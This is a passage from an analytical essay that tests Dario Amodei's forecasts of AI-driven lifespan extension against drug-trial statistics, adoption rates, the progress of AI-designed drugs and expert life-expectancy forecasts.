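If a GLP-1 drug lowered everyone's death rate by 13%, life expectancy in the invented population would rise once, by 1.4 years. To raise life expectancy by a year every year, researchers would need another drug this effective every 17 months. The 1.4-year figure is optimistic because it assumes that healthy people benefit as much as high-risk patients.

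The next table compares the three American declines with the requirement for escape velocity. The last column is the yearly fall multiplied by the disease's share of all deaths when the decline began.

| Cause of death | Yearly fall | How long it lasted | Share of all deaths at the start | Effect on the overall death rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infections, 1938–1952 | 8.2% | 14 years | At most a third | Up to 2.7% a year |
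| HIV, 1996–1997 | 47% | 1 year | 1.3% | 0.6%, once |
| Coronary heart disease, 1980–2009 | 3.7% | 29 years | Over a quarter | About 1% a year |
| Escape velocity | 10% | Indefinitely | All deaths | 10% a year |

Among the causes responsible for a large share of deaths, infections saw the fastest fall in death rates. Infections also killed many children and young adults, so each death prevented added more years of life. Death rates fell even faster among girls and young women in post-war Japan, during a similar decline in infectious disease. Death rates from the causes that dominate after 65 have never fallen at a comparable pace.

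### Ten years and a one-in-twelve chance

These histories differ in where the time went.

| Advance | Discovery behind it | First use or approval | Wide use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penicillin | 1928 | 1942 | Mid-1940s |
| Statins | 1973 | 1987 | A quarter of Americans over 40 by 2012 |
| HIV combination therapy | Virus identified in 1983 | 1996 | 1997 in the United States |
| GLP-1 drugs | 1980s | 2005 | One in eight American adults by late 2025, in a poll by KFF |
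| COVID-19 vaccines | Virus sequenced in January 2020 | December 2020 | 2021 in rich countries |

Most drugs that enter human trials never reach patients. Phase I trials test safety in small groups, phase II trials look for signs that the drug works, and phase III trials measure its benefit in large groups. *Challenges of Psychiatry Drug Development and the Role of Human Pharmacology Models* calls phase II the "killing ground" for new drugs. It draws on an analysis by the American industry group BIO, which followed drugs in development from 2006 to 2015 and later updated its figures.

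| Stage | Drugs that pass, 2006–2015 | Drugs that pass, 2011–2020 | Average years, 2011–2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phase I | 63% | 52% | 2.3 |
| Phase II | 31% | 29% | 3.6 |
| Phase III | 58% | 58% | 3.3 |
| Regulatory review | 85% | 91% | 1.3 |
| Whole process | 9.6% | 7.9% | 10.5 |

Wong, Siah and Lo (2018), in *Estimation of clinical trial success rates and related parameters*, used trial records for more than 21,000 compounds and estimated a somewhat higher overall success rate, 13.8%. All these figures start with the first human trial and leave out the years of laboratory work before it.

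Drug research has also become far more expensive. Jack Scannell and colleagues calculated in 2012 that the number of new drugs approved per billion dollars of research spending, adjusted for inflation, had halved about every nine years since 1950. They called this "Eroom's law", spelling "Moore" backwards, because Moore's law describes the steady improvement of computer chips. The decline stopped around 2010, and output per dollar rose modestly over the following decade, partly because companies shifted towards cancers and rare diseases, for which regulators accept smaller trials.

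Death rates kept falling during those sixty years, partly because companies spent much more and partly because older treatments reached more people. A tenfold increase in discoveries would therefore not necessarily make death rates fall ten times as fast.

### Do strong treatments need only short trials?

On the ten-year delay, Amodei argues that trials are slow largely because most drugs barely work, so researchers need huge studies to measure a small benefit against the side effects. He writes that the average cancer drug extends survival by a few months. He thinks the whole process could take about a year for drugs that work very well. In February 2026, he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that trials would go much faster, though "not infinitely fast", and that approval rules date from an era of weak drugs.

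The statistics of trials support him on drugs that lower the death rate at once. Suppose that researchers divide people into two equal groups and want an 80% chance of detecting a real effect at the usual standard of significance. They need to observe about

31.4 ÷ (ln r)² deaths,

where r is the death rate in the treated group divided by the rate in the other group. If 2% of untreated people die each year, the requirements are as follows. A person-year is one person followed for one year.

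| Reduction in the death rate | Deaths needed | Person-years needed |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2,800 | 150,000 |
| 13%, as with GLP-1 drugs | 1,600 | 87,000 |
| 30%, as in the simvastatin trial | 250 | 15,000 |
| 50% | 65 | 4,400 |
| 80% | 12 | 1,000 |

A trial of a drug that halves deaths would need to follow 4,400 people for one year, whereas a trial of one that prevents a tenth of deaths would need to follow 30,000 people for five years. A single company could easily run the first trial.

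A drug that slows ageing would look weak in a short trial, even if it eventually lengthened life greatly. In the invented population, about 2% of 75-year-olds die each year. A drug that immediately halved their death rate would add 5.2 years to their lives on average. A drug that halved the Gompertz slope from then on would add slightly more, 5.9 years, but would prevent only about 2.5% of deaths in the first year, because the death rates of treated and untreated people would start equal and diverge slowly. To detect the second drug's effect, researchers would need more than two million volunteers in a one-year trial, about 16,000 in a five-year trial, or about 1,600 in a ten-year trial.

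Amodei's argument therefore works much better for rejuvenation than for slowing ageing. A treatment that returned 75-year-olds to the death rate of 55-year-olds would prevent 86% of deaths, and a trial with fewer than a thousand person-years could detect the effect. He acknowledges that ageing "plays out over decades" and hopes that reliable measures of biological age will let researchers avoid the wait.

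In *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials*, Ruxandra Teslo objects that Amodei confuses a drug's chance of success with the time needed to test it. She writes that he gave one year as the length of a trial in the interview. In the transcript, Patel supposes this figure, though Amodei's essay contains a similar estimate. Her main point stands either way, because companies must still recruit patients, satisfy regulators and wait for the outcome that matters.

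Osteoporosis, which weakens bones, is her best example. After researchers remove their ovaries, rats lose bone much as women do after menopause, and drugs' effects in these rats predict their effects in people so well that 83.7% of phase III trials succeed. Yet only two drugs are in late-stage development. Showing that a drug prevents fractures typically requires following 10,000 to 16,000 people for three to five years, at a cost of $500 million to $1 billion.

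The osteoporosis example shows that a high success rate alone won't attract investment when trials are long. It doesn't quite refute Amodei, because osteoporosis drugs compete with existing treatments that prevent many fractures, and a much stronger drug would need fewer patients in its trials. Teslo cites a 2015 comparison in which blood cancers attracted 112% more private research money than solid tumours. Regulators accepted early signs of benefit in about 92% of blood-cancer approvals, compared with about half for solid tumours.

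Better drugs would reduce wasted effort. *Can adaptive clinical trials help to solve the productivity crisis* cites a review of 640 phase III programmes, of which 54% failed. In 57% of those failures, the drug did not work well enough. If phase II success doubled to 58%, twice as many of the drugs entering trials would reach patients, even if each still took ten years.

### What a short trial leaves unknown

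A one-year trial can't establish how long a benefit will last. If a drug halved the death rate of 75-year-olds for three years and then stopped working, it would add about half a year of life, but its one-year results would be identical to those of a drug that kept working and added 5.2 years.

In 1986, researchers stopped a 282-patient trial of AZT, the first HIV drug, ahead of schedule because 19 people had died on placebo and only one on AZT. US regulators approved the drug the following March. The virus then evolved resistance. A later European trial, which followed 1,749 people without symptoms for about three years, found that starting AZT early did not help them live longer. Lasting control of the virus came only with combination therapy.

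Trials can also miss late or rare harms, which matter most to the young. An extra 0.1 percentage points of yearly death risk would be very hard to detect among 80-year-olds, who die at a rate of 3.4% a year in the invented population, but it would more than double the risk at 40. Someone who started an ageing drug at 40 might also take it for far longer than any trial had lasted.

A treatment's benefit is harder to measure at younger ages because fewer people die. To detect a halving of the death rate, researchers need about 2,600 person-years of observation among 80-year-olds but about 140,000 among 40-year-olds. Doctors would probably have to treat middle-aged people based on trials in older people, supported by blood tests or other indirect measures, and watch for problems over the following decades.

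### Why the COVID-19 vaccines were fast

Amodei's main precedent is the mRNA vaccines against COVID-19, which regulators authorised after nine months. He thinks two months would have been enough. US regulators authorised the first, from Pfizer and BioNTech, on 11 December 2020, eleven months after Chinese scientists published the virus's genetic sequence.

Researchers had already worked on mRNA for decades, and studies of earlier coronaviruses had identified the protein that a COVID-19 vaccine should target. Governments paid for factories and ordered doses before anyone knew whether the vaccines worked, so companies could run several stages of development at once without risking all the money themselves.

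The epidemic also sped up testing. Pfizer's trial had about 43,000 volunteers and measured cases of illness rather than deaths. Within four months of its start, 170 people had fallen ill, 162 of them in the placebo group. The trial would have taken much longer if the virus had been rare.

Even this trial couldn't show an effect on overall mortality. In the first six months, deaths from all causes numbered 15 in the vaccine group and 14 in the placebo group. Evidence that the vaccines prevented deaths came mostly from the millions of people who took them in 2021. Mass use also revealed problems that the trial had been too small or too short to detect, including rare heart inflammation, mainly in young men, and a decline in protection against infection within months.

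For an ageing treatment, regulators could copy the overlapping stages and the advance funding, but trials would not produce results as quickly unless the treatment lowered death rates immediately or regulators accepted a substitute measure, such as a blood test. Getting a substitute accepted can also be slow. Teslo describes a 12-year effort to have bone density accepted as a substitute for fractures.

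### How widely and quickly people get treated

How much a treatment lowers national death rates depends on how many people take it and how quickly they start. If a drug halves the death rate but only 60% of people take it, life expectancy in the invented population rises by 4.2 years instead of seven. If everyone starts taking the drug within seven years, the overall death rate falls by about 10% a year, which is escape velocity for that period. If uptake takes twenty years, as it roughly did for statins, the rate falls by 3.4% a year.

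Amodei writes that medicines, once developed, generally reach the people who need them, which is broadly right for rich countries. He is less confident about the rest of the world. He told Patel that getting COVID-19 vaccines to everyone took a year and a half, and that health workers are still trying to eradicate polio in remote parts of Africa after half a century of vaccination. He also worries that cures might not reach someone in rural Mississippi, and that the approval system could be overwhelmed by the number of new drugs.

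A treatment can lower death rates in rich countries long before it does in poor ones, as happened with HIV. Combination therapy cost $10,000 to $15,000 per patient a year in the United States, which few Africans could afford. About a decade after American deaths from HIV had halved, HIV and tuberculosis were still shortening adult lives by ten years or more in part of rural South Africa.

Progress is also uneven within rich countries. Between 1980 and 2009, coronary death rates fell by about 3.8% a year for white American men but only 2.9% for Black men. Even though the National Health Service offers free treatment to everyone in England, women's life expectancy fell in 1,270 of 6,791 communities there between 2014 and 2019, and men's fell in 784, according to research cited by Bonnet and colleagues.

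## How much AI could speed this up, and what forecasters expect

Amodei expects AI to make biology advance about ten times as fast. If AI brought a century of gains at the past rate in ten years, life expectancy would rise from 85 to about 110, so a lifespan of 150 also requires controlling ageing. Most forecasters who have quantified AI's effect expect neither by 2100.

### The case for a tenfold speed-up

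Amodei argues that a few discoveries drive most progress in biology. He counts about one major advance a year, usually a tool for measuring or altering living things, such as genome sequencing or the gene editor CRISPR. He thinks these advances account for more than half of all progress and that most of the rest of medicine follows from them, so if AI made them ten times as often, medicine as a whole would move about ten times as fast.

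He gives several reasons why more intelligence would bring more of these discoveries. The same few researchers tend to make them, which suggests skill rather than luck. Many could have been made earlier. For example, biologists knew about CRISPR in bacteria in the 1980s but took another 25 years to realise it could edit genes. Successful projects were often small and short of money. Most discoveries also don't depend on one another, so millions of copies of an AI could pursue many of them at once.

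Some delays would remain, because cells and animals take time to grow and many experiments have to build on earlier ones. Amodei is therefore very sceptical that AI could deliver 100 years of progress in one year. He is open to 1,000 years of progress in five to ten, though he admits this may sound absurd.

Lockwood, in *From Machines of Loving Grace*, calls the point about repeat discoverers "powerfully compelling". But scientists who make one big discovery also get more money, better students and larger laboratories, which help with the next. The CRISPR example is also less clear than it looks, because slow thinking accounts for only part of the 25 years. Biologists also needed sequenced genomes and many experiments to work out what CRISPR does in bacteria.

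Mathematics provides better evidence that AI can make discoveries. According to *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026), OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to a Millennium Prize problem, one of the field's most famous open questions, in September 2026, and AI had solved hundreds of other open problems by October. However, computers can check proofs, while biological discoveries take longer to test because biologists have to wait for cells to divide and patients to recover.

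### How much of research is waiting

Suppose that a research project spends a share w of its time waiting for experiments, patients or permission, and that AI makes everything else s times faster. The whole project then speeds up by a factor of

1 ÷ (w + (1 − w)/s).

If waiting takes up half of research time, even infinitely fast thinking would only double the pace. For a tenfold speed-up, waiting must take up less than a tenth of that time.

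Blekhman, in *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)*, argues that thinking is rarely what holds biomedical research back. A grant takes 12 to 18 months from application to award, with no guarantee of success, and recruiting volunteers for a clinical study takes years. McCarty, in *Levers for Biological Progress*, adds that laboratory work is slow too. Copying a piece of DNA and putting it into cells takes up to a week, and human cells divide only about once a day.

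Amodei's answer is to run many more projects in parallel. Ten times as many projects would produce ten times as many discoveries a year, even if each took as long as before, but the first results would arrive no sooner. Drugs have recently taken an average of 10.5 years to go from first human trial to approval, so if AI increased the number of new candidates tenfold tomorrow, the extra approvals would start in about 2037.

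The delays add up when one treatment has to build on another. Three rounds of human trials, each based on the results of the last, would take more than 30 years at the recent pace, but roughly three at Amodei's estimate of about a year per drug. His forecast of five to ten years therefore depends heavily on short trials. Short trials are realistic for treatments that reduce deaths immediately, but much less so for treatments that slow ageing.

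A shortage of good data could also hold AI back. McCarty notes that biologists can't reliably predict even whether a bacterium will make a working protein from a plant gene. When researchers deleted the important gene Akt1 in mice, about 40% of the animals died as newborns, while the rest seemed entirely normal. Teslo sees a circular problem, because AI needs detailed data from people, especially from small early trials, to design better drugs, and those trials are slow to set up.

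Amodei replies that critics picture AI as a tool for analysing existing data, whereas he means a "virtual biologist" that designs experiments, directs them through robots or human assistants, and invents new ways of measuring. A reader responding at Asimov Press goes further and argues that today's slow trials hardly matter if a century of science takes five to ten years. The reader points to John von Neumann, who discovered no drugs but helped invent the computers that researchers later used to find many. This response assumes the speed-up that the critics doubt. The von Neumann example also fits a slower timetable, since computers took decades to become important in drug research.

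More research might not mean more progress. Drug companies have increased their spending for sixty years while producing fewer and fewer new drugs per billion dollars. In *How AI could slow scientific progress*, Narayanan and Kapoor call for AI tools that address real bottlenecks, such as finding errors, instead of just increasing output.

These objections count more against Amodei's dates than against the outcome he predicts. McCarty thinks researchers can remove many of the delays. For example, they could replace the standard laboratory bacterium, which divides every 20 minutes, with one that divides every 9.4 minutes. The price of making DNA fell 200-fold in about 25 years, though it has not fallen since 2020.

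### AI-designed drugs in trials

As of October 2026, US regulators had not fully approved any drug that AI discovered or designed, according to IntuitionLabs' *AI Drug Discovery FDA Approvals* (2026). The most advanced candidate, rentosertib, is in phase III trials for a lung-scarring disease.

AI-discovered drugs do unusually well in early safety trials but not clearly better than other drugs in later trials. *How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?* found in 2024 that 80% to 90% passed phase I, but only about 40% passed phase II. The Boston Consulting Group analysis covered about two dozen molecules. ProMarket reports that the firm judged AI's overall effect to be positive but modest.

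About 18% of AI-discovered drugs would go from first trial to approval if they do as well as other drugs in the later stages, where 58% pass phase III and 91% pass regulatory review. The recent figure for all drugs is 7.9%. AI would then slightly more than double the number of approvals from a given number of candidates, but more than four in five candidates would still fail.

Even this improvement is uncertain. The research firm PitchBook found that AI-focused companies had completed only ten clinical trials, according to BioSpace's *AI-Enabled Clinical Improvements Confirm Biotech Hype as Success Rates Rise*. If four of ten trials succeed, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 12% to 74%. Some failures have been serious. Schrödinger, which designs drugs by computer, halted its drug SGR-2921 in August 2025 after two treatment-related deaths, according to IntuitionLabs.

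People also disagree about which drugs to credit to AI. The Manifold prediction market question *How many AI-generated drugs will be approved by the FDA* excludes drugs for which AI only helped choose the biological target. Enthusiasts are often less strict. Transformer's *Why AI won't cure cancer anytime soon* describes a cancer vaccine that people on X credited to AI, although its first human trial began in September 2022, before ChatGPT existed, and laboratory work had started years earlier.

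The drug industry expects far less than a tenfold increase soon. Axios' *How AI is supercharging drug development* (2026) reports survey data suggesting that the number of new drug programmes could grow by more than 10% in three to five years, whereas a tenfold increase would be 900% growth. However, Amodei has in mind much stronger AI than the modelling software that companies are buying now.

Even after a drug is approved, measuring a fall in deaths can take years. GLP-1 drugs had been on sale for 11 years before a large trial showed that they prevented deaths. The disease that rentosertib treats is rare, so even a perfect cure would barely change national death rates.

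### AI in the laboratory and the clinic

AI-run laboratory work is further still from affecting mortality, because its discoveries must first become treatments. Scientists can design a new protein quickly on a computer, but they still have to make it. McCarty explains that for a protein of 1,000 amino acids, they must buy a 3,000-letter stretch of DNA for hundreds of dollars, insert it into living cells and extract the protein. Robots would also have to handle unexpected faults. At one London laboratory, researchers took six months to discover that a chemical leaking from a rubber gasket was spoiling an experiment.

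*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers and colleagues, 2026) reports on a randomised trial of about 106,000 women in Sweden. Radiologists who used AI detected 80.5% of breast cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% for the usual pairs of radiologists without it, and raised no more false alarms. Cancers diagnosed between screenings were 12% less common in the AI group, but that difference could be due to chance.

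These results are about detecting cancer, and earlier detection does not always save a life. A trial needs about 2,800 breast cancer deaths to have a good chance of showing a 10% reduction in such deaths. If 0.05% of the women died of breast cancer each year, a group of 106,000 would take more than fifty years to have that many deaths.

The effect on average lifespan would be small in any case. If breast cancer caused 3% of women's deaths at every age and AI prevented a tenth of the deaths from it, life expectancy in the invented population would rise by about 11 days.

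### A century of progress in ten years

The next table converts Amodei's speed-up into death rates, assuming that life expectancy starts at 85 and that the past trend adds a quarter of a year per calendar year.

| Past progress fitted into ten years | Life expectancy at the end | Yearly fall in all death rates |
|---|---|---|
| 50 years | 97.5 | 12% |
| 100 years | 110 | 22% |
| 260 years | 150 | 48% |

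For life expectancy to reach 150, AI would have to speed up the trend 26-fold for ten years, adding 6.5 years of life expectancy per calendar year, or 52-fold for five years, adding 13. Amodei's more speculative figure of 1,000 years of progress would be more than enough if the trend continued, but nobody has evidence about where it would lead over such a period.

The rate in every row of the table exceeds escape velocity. If AI compressed even 50 years of progress into ten, people would reach escape velocity long before life expectancy rose to 150, though perhaps only temporarily.

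If life expectancy rose by 25 years over a decade, a woman who lived through that decade from age 60 to 70 would end it with the death rate of a 45-year-old today. She would have about 40 years left on average, compared with 27 when she was 60. If progress then stopped, her risk of death would again double every seven years, and she would die at about 110 on average.

Amodei defends his larger figure by arguing that smooth trends in complex systems always combine very different components, so human science would probably have found a way to continue this one. The insurer Swiss Re describes a less smooth trend in *The future of life expectancy*, with waves of fast improvement separated by slow periods. Better treatment of heart disease and a decline in smoking drove the last big wave, which ended in about 2010. Control of ageing could start another wave, but the earlier ones had different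 causes, so they are little help in judging whether it will.

Amodei's compressed century therefore includes control of ageing only if human scientists would otherwise have achieved it within about 100 years. He points out that some turtles live 200 years, so humans are clearly not at a theoretical limit. The turtles' lifespan is good evidence that an animal's body can last that long, but weak evidence that a medicine could make a human body last that long. Amodei guesses that researchers most need a reliable measure of biological age, one that a drug could not improve without also slowing ageing. Existing epigenetic clocks do not meet that standard.

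### If the treatments exist but nobody knows

Amodei has said that people might double the lifespan without knowing it at first. This suggests a weaker claim, that the treatments will exist within five to ten years but life expectancy will not have risen much by then.

This weaker reading also explains why he places escape velocity after lifespans reach 150. If a treatment halved the pace of ageing, newborns would live past 150 on average, but each person's remaining life expectancy would still shrink with age.

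Researchers could quite soon test part of the claim that lifespan will double. If everyone aged at half speed, death rates at every adult age would fall by about 5% a year, and after three years they would be 14% lower. Statisticians would notice this long before anyone turned 150. But they could not tell within ten years whether the treatment would keep working for a century, as it would have to for lifespan to double.

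### Treatments that arrive in 2045

Steele points out that people who want to live much longer don't need every cure at once, as long as each one arrives in time. For example, a vaccine might have saved a child from polio in the 1950s. Statins might then have prevented a heart attack in the 2000s, letting the same person live long enough to receive a new cancer treatment in the 2020s.

Suppose the first effective treatment for ageing arrives in 2045, when someone who is 40 now will be about 59. If it takes the recent average of 10.5 years to get from first human trial to approval, that trial would have to begin in about 2034. The table compares two treatments that people in the invented population might receive in 2045, assuming no other medical progress.

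| Age now | Chance of being alive in 2045 | Years gained if ageing then slows by half | Years gained from one 20-year reset |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 97% | 16 | 19 |
| 60 | 77% | 4 | 15 |
| 70 | 49% | 2 | 12 |
| 80 | 14% | Less than 1 | 9 |

The 40-year-old would live to about 102 on average with slower ageing and about 105 with the reset. They would need better treatments during the following decades to live much longer. If escape velocity began in 2045, their risk of death would stay at about 0.42% a year, and they could expect to live another 240 years.

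The date matters much more to older people. If the treatment came in 2035 instead, the 40-year-old's chance of living to see it would rise only from 97% to 99%, but the 70-year-old's would rise from 49% to 83%.

### What forecasters expect

Ordinary health forecasts show American life expectancy rising only slightly. IHME (2024), a health research institute in Seattle, expects it to rise from 78.3 years in 2022 to 79.9 in 2035 and 80.4 in 2050, an average gain of less than a month per year.

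The most direct forecast of AI's effect comes from a survey conducted from 16 June to 7 July 2026. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports that the median expert expects US life expectancy to reach 85 in 2100 if AI progresses slowly until 2030, and 95 if it progresses rapidly. Even the higher figure implies a modest acceleration. US life expectancy rose by about 13 years in the 77 years from 1946 to 2023, and under the rapid forecast it would rise by 16 in the next 77. In the invented population, death rates would have to fall by about 2% a year to produce that gain, which is a fifth of the rate needed for escape velocity.

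Many of the forecasters thought the gains would be uneven across income groups. They expected a larger proportional effect on tuberculosis, HIV and malaria, which together killed about 2.5 million people in 2023. The median expert forecast was 1.65 million deaths from these diseases in 2050 with slow AI progress and 500,000 with rapid progress.

Experts also differ widely around the median. In an earlier survey of the same panel, the most optimistic quarter of experts predicted that AI-discovered drugs would make up 50% of sales of newly approved US drugs in 2040, while the least optimistic quarter predicted 10% (Wladawsky-Berger, 2025). The panel consists of leading AI experts, superforecasters (people with an excellent record of predicting world events) and members of the public, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, and expertise in AI may not help much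 in judging how hard ageing is to treat.

Specialists in ageing disagree even more. In an older survey, 60 gerontologists estimated the life expectancy of someone born in 2100. Their median answer was 100 years, but the mean was 292, so a few must have answered many centuries.

Kurzweil puts escape velocity at about 2032, and de Grey gives a 50% chance of reaching it by the mid-to-late 2030s, according to the encyclopedia entry *Longevity escape velocity*. Matt Kaeberlein, a biologist of ageing, calls such expectations "faith, not science" in Everlife Capital's *Longevity escape velocity* and says that no data support them. For Kurzweil's date to hold for people alive today, death rates at older ages, which now fall by about 2% a year, would have to be falling by 10% a year within six years.

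Prediction markets are less useful for such distant events because traders have little reason to correct a bad price if they will never collect the winnings. Manifold's play-money market *Will US life expectancy in 2050 be 100 or above?* can't be settled for more than twenty years, and its *Will someone born before 2001 live to be 150?* may stay open until 2150.

### A bet on a 150-year-old

The biologist Steven Austad and S. Jay Olshansky have bet on a similar question. The Herald reports that each put $150 into an investment fund on 15 September 2000, and that they doubled the total to $600 in 2016. Austad's heirs will collect if somebody reaches 150 by the year 2150; otherwise Olshansky's will. McCann adds in *Wanna Bet?* that the 150-year-old must still be of sound mind, and that Olshansky's side expected 130 to be the upper limit.

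The 150-year-old would now be at least about 26. *What Stops Us From Living to 200* (Brown, 2026) reports that Austad still believes this person is alive. The oldest living person, Ethel Caterham, turned 117 in August 2026.

Austad can win his bet with much slower progress than Amodei predicts, because he needs only one survivor. About 130 million people were born in 2000. If they all had the invented population's death rates, and those rates fell by 3% a year at every age from now on, about 300 would reach 150. At 2% a year, almost certainly none would. Death rates among older Japanese women fell by more than 3% a year in the 1980s, so this pace has a precedent. But it would have to continue for more than a century and extend to people over 110, whose death rates have hardly fallen so far.

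Neither Austad nor Olshansky expects ordinary progress to be enough. In *Have We Maxed Out on Life Expectancy Gains?*, Austad says they have always agreed that someone would have to find a way to slow ageing, probably by the middle of this century. He calls Olshansky's 2024 study of slowing gains compelling about the recent past but says it "changes nothing about our bet". De Grey is more critical of the study. He accepts its evidence that large gains require a breakthrough against ageing, but complains that its title calls radical life extension implausible when the study gives no reason why the breakthrough won't come.

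His complaint is fair if "implausible" is a judgement about future biology, but weaker if the word describes what existing medicine can achieve. According to the study itself, new treatments could change the outcome.

### Predictions that have come due

Past predictions about lifespan have been both too low and too high. Japanese women's life expectancy passed Olshansky's 1990 ceiling of 85 within 15 years. Vaupel's straight-line projection of life expectancy has been too high since 2000. In 2004, de Grey thought his target for rejuvenating mice would very likely be met within ten years if researchers had enough money, but nobody has met it yet. Gefen notes that Kurzweil has set ambitious dates before, though his latest one has not yet arrived.

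Forecasts of AI itself have mostly been too cautious. In October 2026, Todd scored 18 months of these forecasts and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast was that AI would solve a problem as hard as a Millennium Prize problem around 2054, about 28 years too late. Todd had predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026, but it reached 94% by September. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* also found that in an earlier tournament, superforecasters were especially likely to underestimate AI.

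Forecasters were more accurate on FrontierMath. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports a median forecast of 40% for the end of 2025, compared with an actual score of 40.7%.

This record is a reason to take early dates for powerful AI seriously. It is weaker evidence about life expectancy in 2100, because the panel's forecast of 95 years already assumes rapid AI progress. The experts could have underestimated AI progress and still be right about how it would affect death rates.

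Todd found that AI company leaders were only slightly too optimistic. Developments they expected in six months usually took six to 18 months. If the same ratio held for Amodei's forecast that curing major diseases would take "less than a decade", the cures might take up to 30 years, until the 2050s. But most of the predictions Todd scored concerned the abilities and sales of AI systems, which companies can improve without running clinical trials. Most forecasters, including Todd, also expected AI to have no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and they were right. AI's effect on death rates may be similarly slow to appear, since it also depends on how quickly institutions adopt something new.

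### Where success would show first

The earliest convincing sign would probably be a randomised trial in which an ageing treatment clearly reduced deaths from all causes among people in their seventies or eighties. National statistics would follow. The most useful are yearly death rates at ages 60 to 90. Most deaths in rich countries occur at or near these ages, so the rates vary little by chance, and progress against child deaths or overdoses hardly affects them.

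Life expectancy at 65 combines the death rates from that age onwards into a single number. The Social Security Administration's *Period Life Expectancy* (2024) gives it for the United States for every year since 1940. The table shows how fast life expectancy at 65 would rise in the invented population if the claims came true, with recent Japanese figures for comparison.

| Scenario | Yearly fall in death rates at 60 to 90 | Yearly rise in life expectancy at 65 |
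|---|---|---|
| Japanese women, recent pace | About 2% | 1 month |
| Everyone ages at half speed | 5% | 5 months |
| Escape velocity | 10% | 10 months |
| A century of past progress in ten years | 22% | 2.3 years |
| Life expectancy of 150 in ten years | 48% | 6.3 years |

A one-year fall in the death rate would be weak evidence that a treatment had slowed ageing. The American death rate has recently fallen by nearly 5% a year for three years, largely because COVID-19 and overdose deaths declined. Statisticians could rule out such explanations by looking at causes of death. A treatment for ageing should reduce deaths from cancer, heart disease, infections and falls at about the same time, whereas a cure for cancer would reduce only cancer deaths.

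Even a very good treatment could have little visible effect on national death rates at first if uptake were slow. If one in ten older people took a drug that halved their risk of death, the national death rate at those ages would drop once, by only 5%. Comparing users with everyone else would show a larger difference, but people who seek out new treatments are often already healthier and richer. Trials would remain the better evidence until most older people had access to the drug.
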